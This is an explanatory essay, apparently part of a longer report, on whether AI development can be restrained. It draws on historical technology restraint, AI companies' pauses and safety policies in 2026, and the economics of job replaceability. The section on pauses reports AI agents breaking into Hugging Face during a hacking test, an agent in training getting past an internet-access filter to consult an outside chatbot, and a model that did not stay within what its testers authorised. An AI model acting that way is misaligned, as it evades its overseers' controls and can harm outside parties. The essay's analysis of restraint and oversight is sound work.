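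### Technologies that people held back

Grace thinks people often restrain valuable technologies and then forget that they did. Her examples include fracking, gene drives, genetically modified food and much medical research. She says American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

She helped found AI Impacts, a research group that has studied such cases more closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because of harms to others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three of them: nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These cases, and those of some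 other technologies, differ a lot in who held back and what made them keep holding back.

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that join genes from different organisms. They feared making a dangerous microbe. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. Companies didn't have to comply, though many did.

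Some scientists broke the rules. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the necessary approval, and he lost federal grants as a result. By then the NIH had relaxed many of its rules because the feared accidents hadn't happened. Genetically engineered insulin was on sale in the United States by 1982. The biologists delayed some experiments by months and made laboratories more careful for years, but they never tried to stop the technology.

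**Human cloning.** Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries then banned the cloning of people. The United States never passed a federal ban, but it withheld federal money, and several states passed their own laws. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has verifiably produced a human clone. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group, claimed to have done so in 2002 but never offered proof. The closest anyone has come to breaking these limits is He Jiankui's gene editing of human embryos that became babies, for which he went to prison in China.

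Grace is struck that countries barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, even though it would have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to refrain. Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage, and that one generation of restraint proves little. Cloning's low success rate is another reason to discount this case. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and few parents would accept those odds for a child.

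Still, a generation is a long time. Someone who wants safety research to catch up with AI would be very glad of a thirty-year delay, even if it didn't show that AI could be held off for centuries. Grace points out the related mistake of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

**Nuclear power.** In 1978, Austrians voted narrowly not to switch on a nuclear plant that their country had already built. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima disaster and shut its last three reactors in 2023. Voters and governments enforced these choices at home while France and China kept building reactors. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries resisting nuclear power have lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000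 lives a year. Their neighbours' use of nuclear power didn't force them to reverse their decisions because they could burn other fuels or import electricity, which fits the argument about substitutes.

**Biological weapons.** President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. An international ban took effect in 1975 with no inspectors to enforce it. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Iraq also built biological weapons in the 1980s.

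The United States kept its side of the ban on biological weapons for decades without suffering for it. But it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons are hard to control on a battlefield. Grace herself wonders whether they are useful enough to count as a temptation.

**Geoengineering** involves the largest sums of these examples, but hardly anyone has tried it. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could halt or reverse global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By mid-century, this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world, and at least tens of billions to a large country acting for itself. AI Impacts finds that large countries hold back because there is too little research to show that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose that research,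 which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. In 2021, opposition from Saami and environmental groups stopped a Harvard team's balloon test in Sweden. The American start-up Make Sunsets has been releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide anyway, in amounts far too small to affect the climate.

### How well the cases carry over to AI

AI is probably more tempting than most of these technologies. Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was well above the highest estimate of what countries give up in a year by resisting nuclear power. Revenue isn't the same as social value, but the gap is large enough for the comparison to be useful. Geoengineering could be worth more than that, but its benefits would go to everyone, and nobody could charge for them. The people who decide whether to build AI receive much of the gain because AI companies can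 charge their customers.

Grace argues that there is no underlying economic incentive to build the most dangerous kinds of AI, because a machine that would probably kill its owner is worth nothing to him, however much it could produce first. Developers might still build one by mistake, or because they underestimate the danger. If she is right, convincing developers of the danger could partly substitute for a treaty. This would help much less with AI that only puts people out of work, which is what Mechanize is trying to build.

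Drago thinks people can create substitutes where none exist. Solar and wind power couldn't compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments subsidised them until they could. He wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that assists workers, before automation makes those workers too poor to be good customers. The analogy is imperfect because solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, while an assistant that needs a person beside it may always cost more than a machine that doesn't. Drago admits that neither he nor Mechanize can guarantee success.

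His best objection is that Mechanize's theory is close to unfalsifiable. Any technology that arrives counts as confirmation, and any that doesn't can be said to lack a decisive advantage or to be coming later. Testing the theory would require saying in advance which technologies offer a decisive advantage and how soon they should appear. Barnett and colleagues do neither for the historical cases.

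Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that Mechanize's argument ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. He describes a contest in which some people build tools for coordination and AI that empowers humans, while others try to make human labour worthless as fast as possible. The history of nuclear weapons, Mechanize's favourite example, partly supports him. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it, and Sweden abandoned its programme before building a bomb. Governments failed to prevent the bomb, but they kept it away from most countries that could have made it. That took decades of treaties, inspections, threats and security guarantees, and governments may not have that long with AI.

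Mechanize's conduct is hard to reconcile with the idea that individuals don't matter. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Its founders want automation soon because it could bring medical cures in time for people alive today, but that is a reason to hire engineers only if those engineers can change the date. If they can, automation should come later when enough of them decline to join. Drago suspects that the company calls automation inevitable because it needs scarce recruits. That may be unfair to the founders, who may be sincere, and he is recruiting for a rival vision himself, but the tension in the essay doesn't depend on their motives.

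### Individuals, professions and governments

In all of these cases, the restraint came from groups that could deny money, permission or respect to anyone who went ahead. No one person stopped a technology by declining to work on it, and individuals mattered mostly by getting those groups to act.

The pause on recombinant DNA research grew out of a telephone call in 1971, when the biologist Robert Pollack objected to Paul Berg's plan to give bacteria genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted other scientists, postponed the experiment and later led the call for a wider pause. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson spent years arguing against biological weapons, and he sent his case to Henry Kissinger, a former colleague, in the months before Nixon renounced them. Nixon also had military reasons, so Meselson may only have hastened the decision.

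Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd asked colleagues to keep their findings about nuclear fission secret because he feared a German bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in April anyway, and others followed. One refusal was enough to undo an informal pact, much as the futility claim predicts. The following year American scientists set up a system to withhold sensitive papers from journals, which worked much better. Szilárd wanted to stay ahead of Germany, not to stop the bomb, but the episode suggests that a profession's gatekeepers can enforce restraint when personal appeals fail.

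AI has weaker gatekeepers than biology had in the 1970s. Berg's colleagues depended heavily on a single public funder that could cut off their grants. AI researchers don't need a licence, and private companies pay for most of the frontier work. An AI researcher who wanted to repeat what Pollack did would therefore have to persuade executives or legislators as well as her peers.

People who leave a project can also influence its technology from outside. Joseph Rotblat quit the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. The project continued without him, but he went on to help found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in private and helped prepare the way for arms control treaties. Historians write less about the scientists who argued and lost, so these stories can't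 be used to estimate the odds of success.

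## Whether AI companies have held back under competition

No single funder can cut off AI researchers' money, so restraint at the frontier has depended mostly on the companies themselves. Their conduct is a rough test of the futility claim. If competition rules out restraint, companies will abandon safety promises when those promises threaten to slow them down, and none will voluntarily give up part of its lead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, which largely fits the claim. Later that year it also delayed its next model, though nothing forced it to.

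### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The voluntary policy requires the company to add stricter safeguards once a model develops certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In the first version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. It later described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

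Anthropic removed that language from version 3.0, which it released on 24 February 2026. The new policy lists what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It separately lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic will adopt these stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

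Anthropic (2026) said its original plan had relied on clear danger signs that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the signs were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue they were safe, but the tests didn't show they were dangerous either. A slower laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable spy agencies is "currently not possible".

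Anthropic mainly argued against unilateral restraint, and added that a developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report another reason, which was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

This is good evidence for the futility claim, since Anthropic itself blamed competition. But the old promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also did not lower any existing safeguards in February. It gave up a promise about future models when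 keeping that promise looked likely to become expensive.

Anthropic had done something similar before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having defined the fourth in the detail it first promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but anyone relying on a company's voluntary promise should probably expect the company to revise it before it becomes a serious burden.

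Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to support it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the company similar credit for breaking its commitment openly. But the change also gave up a warning that people would have believed, because a leading developer would have to make sacrifices to pause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and Williams and Freund doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would alarm anyone as much as a pause.

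The policy's early history is some evidence against the futility claim. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and eleven companies besides Anthropic now have one. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks. None of these companies had to follow a rival in accepting limits, even loose ones. Williams and Freund worry that companies could now cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

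### Pauses after something went wrong

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI responded by stopping some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. For two weeks it paused the part that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet.

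Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. In August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September. After an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, OpenAI ended that run and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites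 during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), explains that the model didn't reliably stay within what its testers had authorised. Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, used the delay to suggest that companies could manage without an industry-wide slowdown.

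These episodes disprove the crudest version of the futility claim, that no company can stop for any reason. They are weaker evidence on whether a company will stop before it has had a scare. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to consider lawsuits, investigations and a possible worse attack the following week, so pausing may have been the profitable choice. GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of restraint because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model, although a company also has commercial reasons not to sell a product it expects to misbehave.

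Stopping after accidents also helps only if the accidents are survivable. NDTV Profit reports that David Robinson, a safety employee who resigned from OpenAI, objects to the company's reliance on trial and error for this reason. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Rivals didn't wait for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and finished training two unreleased models between August and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet OpenAI seems to have stayed competitive. By late November it had published results for GPT-6.2 and for a newer internal model that scored better, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This may be partly because the September pause, read literally, applied to work in which models use tools,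 and pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, doesn't need them.

Nobody can say with any confidence what the pauses cost, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. OpenAI presumably lost some revenue by not selling GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it may also have avoided an accident that would have cost it far more.

Delaying a release also does less to slow the race than delaying research. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A developer that does this loses sales but can still use the withheld model to build the next one. If recursive self-improvement is the main danger, withholding a model protects customers from that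 model but does little to reduce the main danger.

### A delay that Anthropic chose

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is harder to reconcile with the futility claim. The company moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic wanted time to study how well its models were behaving and to protect them from theft. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. It also moved engineers to safety work, so the delay used some of the company's scarcest labour as well as time.

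If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, the six-week delay was equal to almost half its lead. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion every six weeks. That is a generous upper limit on the revenue lost to the delay, because customers keep paying for the existing models. Anthropic can also apply whatever its researchers learn during the wait to the run, so the delay may set the finished model back by less than six weeks.

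The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic was moving. Early in November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an eleven-week investigation of the company's research, drawing on internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. At that rate, a year with a six-week halt in all progress would still bring about 1.7 years of progress at the old pace.

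METR's data, gathered between mid-August and late October, show that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic wrote in its stock listing filing, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The data can't show what the later delay achieved, because they were gathered before it.

METR also concluded that Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This matters because most of what outsiders know about the 2026 pauses comes from the companies that paused. Anthropic then redacted parts of METR's evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic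 co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they would also apply to almost any evidence that could settle whether a company was really slowing down.

Under version 3.0 of its policy, introduced in February, Anthropic treats AI research as dangerously automated once a model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the company has already crossed that threshold, though the comparison is loose because METR measured against a later period. If she is right, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to pursuing goals from its own safety roadmap, which it describes as non-binding. The previous policy had an earlier threshold, at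 which Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

A single delay, announced in a year when money was plentiful, is weak evidence of what companies will do in hard times. All these pauses and delays date from July 2026 or later. But Anthropic had said in February that it wouldn't promise to stop alone, and nine months later it did partly stop alone. Competition evidently limited what the company would promise more than what it would do. That gives people inside who argue for caution some chance of influencing decisions, but it gives outsiders little they can count on.

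### Trying to slow down together

Amodei wrote his September essay to get the rest of the industry to act too. He had two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023 because models then were too weak to be worth studying for these dangers. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on safety.

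His plan, which uses the slogan of the "Pacing the Frontier" employee letter, has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its conduct and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
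3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump both opposed a slowdown. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly.

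In *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies can restrain themselves. He notes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was worried enough to write his essay but didn't delay the company's stock listing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank.

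In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to those publicly. These terms came out of a dispute over who controls what evaluators publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* recounts an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide.

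Evaluators could matter a lot even without the power to punish, because joint pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on how quickly firms notice cheating. Evaluators at every frontier company could help firms notice it sooner, but only if they are free to report that a company is moving faster. Anthropic partly redacted this kind of information in November.

On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which involves independent evaluations (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes provisions for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a company could meet all these provisions while developing AI as fast as it liked.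 But through it, direct rivals accepted some of the same checks within weeks of Amodei's essay, under a president who had rejected a slowdown.

In November Amodei asked for legislation that would go much further. It would let regulators block the release, internal use or even training of a model they judged too dangerous, and it would limit recursive self-improvement. He still opposes a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out he was wrong.

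Any agreed speed limit needs a measure, and on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a model's pretraining loss. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over a large sample, so better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss.

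In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, measured on a sample of its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* observes that AI companies usually guard such figures closely. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76. Pachocki expects further dramatic abilities at 0.68 to 0.7 but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and stay within it until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

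Pachocki concedes that the measure has serious faults. Companies use different data, the lowest possible loss is unknown, and the score misses abilities that a model gains after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so a limit based on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in between. Pachocki proposes combining the measure with others, but he named no initial limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer agreeing to a limit.

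OpenAI made a real concession, since its disclosure gave competitors a better idea of where it stands. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, calls the disclosure an olive branch but says OpenAI may favour a measure that suits it. Microsoft soon published a loss of 0.819 for one of its models on the same data, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could reciprocate unusually easily because it had OpenAI's permission to use the test data and already split text into tokens the same way.

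Anthropic hadn't published its own figures when Mowshowitz wrote about the disclosure. He urged it to, but acknowledged that securities law may have prevented it from publishing them, because a company that has just listed its shares must limit what it says in public. Anthropic's quiet period was due to last until 14 December, so its silence until then is poor evidence of whether it would cooperate.

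## How much difference one worker makes: the economics and ethics of replaceability

When Anthropic delayed its next model, it moved engineers to safety work, so its managers evidently think the company's pace depends on what engineers do. But that pace might not depend on any one engineer. If an engineer quits and an equally good one replaces her a month later, the company loses at most a month of her work. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. Economics offers a rough way to estimate it, and philosophers have argued for fifty years about what it excuses.

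### One more worker, less than one more job

An engineer who becomes willing to work on frontier AI competes with other people for the same jobs, so she doesn't simply add one engineer to the field. The founders of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers, asked the economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan how many jobs a person adds by entering a field. His answer, in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, starts from the textbook model of supply and demand.

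With one more person willing to work, employers can fill their posts at slightly lower pay. Lower pay leads them to create some extra jobs, and it leads some other workers to go elsewhere. How much of each happens depends on two elasticities:

- d, for demand: if pay falls by 1 per cent, employers want d per cent more workers.
- s, for supply: if pay falls by 1 per cent, s per cent fewer people want to work in the field.

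O'Keeffe-O'Donovan uses diagrams, but a little algebra gives the exact result:

1. A field employs L people. One more person becomes willing to work in it, which raises supply by a fraction 1/L at the current wage.
2. The wage falls by some small fraction x.
3. Employers now want a fraction dx more workers than before.
4. The number of people willing to work has changed by 1/L − sx.
5. The wage stops falling when these are equal, so dx = 1/L − sx, which gives x = 1/(L(d + s)).
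6. Employment has risen by L × dx, which is d/(d + s) of a job.

The remaining s/(d + s) is the share of a worker who leaves the field to make room. Both figures are averages over many decisions like hers, so 0.8 of a job means something like a four in five chance that the field ends up with one more person.

Here are two cases in a field of 10,000 people:

| | d = 2, s = 0.5 | d = 0.5, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
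| Fall in pay | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Jobs added | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Other workers who leave the field | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the first case, employers have plenty of useful work for extra people to do, and enough money and computing power to support them. Most people already in the field stay when pay drops, either because they love the work or because their skills are worth much less elsewhere. In the second case, employers have a roughly fixed amount of work, perhaps because a shortage of chips limits how many experiments they can run. Their workers could earn about the same in another industry, and many leave when pay drops.

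By the same calculation, if an engineer leaves the field for good, employment falls by 0.8 of a job in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

The answer depends only on the ratio of d to s, and is half a job if they are equal. Economists rarely know either number for a particular line of work. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites two studies of how readily nurses move to or from a single hospital when its pay changes. One estimated the elasticity of supply at between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other at 0.1. If d were 1, the answer would be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 of a job. An estimate for AI researchers is unlikely to be more precise, because their profession is younger and changes faster.

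A sceptic might also object that no employer notices a 0.004 per cent change in pay. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan grants this, but if a thousand newcomers would change hiring and one usually wouldn't, some newcomer must set off the change, and each has a small chance of being the one. On average, he argues, one newcomer has a thousandth of the effect of a thousand. Philosophers disagree about this kind of averaging, as we will see.

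### Where the formula fails

If the number of places is fixed, the formula's answer is too high. British medical schools and barristers' chambers train roughly the same number of people each year however many apply, so one more applicant barely changes that number. A binding minimum wage has a similar effect, because pay can't fall and employers have no reason to hire more.

If an AI team has permission to hire twelve people, that number is fixed for a few months, and when someone turns down an offer, the thirteenth-best candidate gets the job. But managers decide next year's headcount partly based on how easily they filled this year's, so the number of jobs is less fixed over longer periods.

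The error goes the other way for very scarce skills. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan gives the examples of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the trading firm Jane Street. Both had so much trouble finding suitable people that they would hire nearly anyone who met their standards. A suitable person who joins adds close to one whole job, because the post would otherwise stay empty.

Frontier AI also has few employers. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expects this to make a newcomer's effect slightly larger than the formula gives, but that isn't true in general. If the elasticities are constant and the newcomer raises supply by the same percentage at every wage, a single dominant employer still adds d/(d + s) of a job. If the supply curve is a straight line, the employer adds less. The small number of employers therefore matters much less than not knowing d and s.

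### Who does the work, and where the runner-up goes

The formula treats all workers as equally good, but a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best. If she produces q times as much as the typical person who leaves to make room, the field gains q and loses s/(d + s), so its output rises by q − s/(d + s).

Here is how that works out for two people. The numbers are made up for illustration.

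| | Scarce AI researcher | Generalist, such as a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticities | d = 2, s = 0.5 | d = 0.5, s = 2 |
| Jobs added | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Output compared with a typical worker | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Output added to the field | 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 | 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 |

The researcher adds more than one person's work, even though she adds less than one job. The generalist is only 10 per cent better than the person she displaces, but that advantage raises her effect by half, from 0.2 to 0.3. Being good at a job makes the largest proportional difference when someone else would otherwise have taken it.

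These effects are still small relative to the whole field. If the frontier had 5,000 such researchers and progress rose in proportion to their output, the extra 1.3 would bring a year's progress forward by about two hours. The real effect would be smaller, because computing power also limits how fast AI improves. How much a speedup of that size matters depends on what the progress leads to.

What people do after leaving the field also counts. When the generalist takes the job, 0.8 of a recruiter goes to work elsewhere, say at a hospital, and that is a benefit of her choice. If the researcher would otherwise have joined a short-staffed safety nonprofit, that organisation loses nearly all of her 1.5, so the work she gives up may matter as much as the work she adds.

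The runner-up may also stay in the race. Suppose OpenAI hires the researcher and rejects someone who then joins Anthropic. If the researcher had declined, the runner-up would have taken the OpenAI job, and the frontier would have had one fewer researcher. People who say "they would just hire someone else" tend to assume that the runner-up would otherwise be out of work, but good AI researchers who lose out on one offer usually have another.

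### How 80,000 Hours changed its mind

80,000 Hours did much to popularise the idea that replaceability should guide career choice, but has since largely given it up. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the organisation's founders, set out the original argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, someone slightly less good would take the post and save nine, which means that Sophie would save only one extra life a week by taking it.

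If Sophie takes a lucrative job instead and gives most of her pay to good charities, her donations are nearly all extra, because whoever would otherwise have had the job would have kept the money. MacAskill concludes that graduates like Sophie can often do more good by earning and giving, sometimes even in morally controversial industries such as oil, because the harm in those jobs would mostly happen anyway.

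The nine lives were only an example, but the paper's conclusion about charity work depends on that number. MacAskill later guesses that half the benefit of a charity worker's job would have happened without her, which would raise Sophie's difference from one life to five. He also ignores what the displaced doctor does next, apart from a footnote saying that the details can be more complex. If that doctor saves lives elsewhere, Sophie should count some of them.

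In 2015 Benjamin Todd, the other founder of 80,000 Hours, published a retraction titled *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He said the organisation had sometimes presented the misleadingly simple view that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used it to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. He apologised for not correcting this sooner and worried that it had put people off working for good organisations.

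Todd argued that replaceability proves only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If half of a great harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a great harm. He thought that employers often can't find a suitable substitute at the same salary, that the best candidate is often much better than the next, and that the displaced candidate has an impact elsewhere. He advised job candidates to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

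Todd also noticed that people misuse the argument to ignore either the harm or the good in a job because someone else would do it. It is also inconsistent to discount only the harm. An engineer who joins an AI company planning to spend half her time on capabilities and half on safety can't dismiss her capabilities work as replaceable while claiming full credit for her safety work, unless she has some reason to think the two kinds of work differ. For example, a runner-up who cared less about safety could do the capabilities work as well as she would but neglect the safety work.

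80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) calls the replaceability argument "not that strong" and gives several reasons. A job offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so more talent means more work gets done. Replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight. And if you believe the work is harmful, common sense says you shouldn't do it even if it would happen without you.

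High pay is limited evidence because it shows that companies value good researchers highly, while the formula depends on whether they would hire more of them if pay fell. A football club may pay its striker a fortune, but it can still field only eleven players. Fast hiring is better evidence because it shows that the number of posts is growing. Overall, 80,000 Hours is probably right about researchers with rare skills, and less clearly right about jobs that thousands of people could do well.

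An anonymous adviser quoted on the same page takes the other side. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so the adviser argues that one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth to the field, while the experience could make that person much more useful to safety later. This argument doesn't rely on replacement, because the researcher's effect would be small even if she added a whole job to the field. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use such reasoning to justify unethical acts, but doesn't reject it outright.

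### When AI systems do the research

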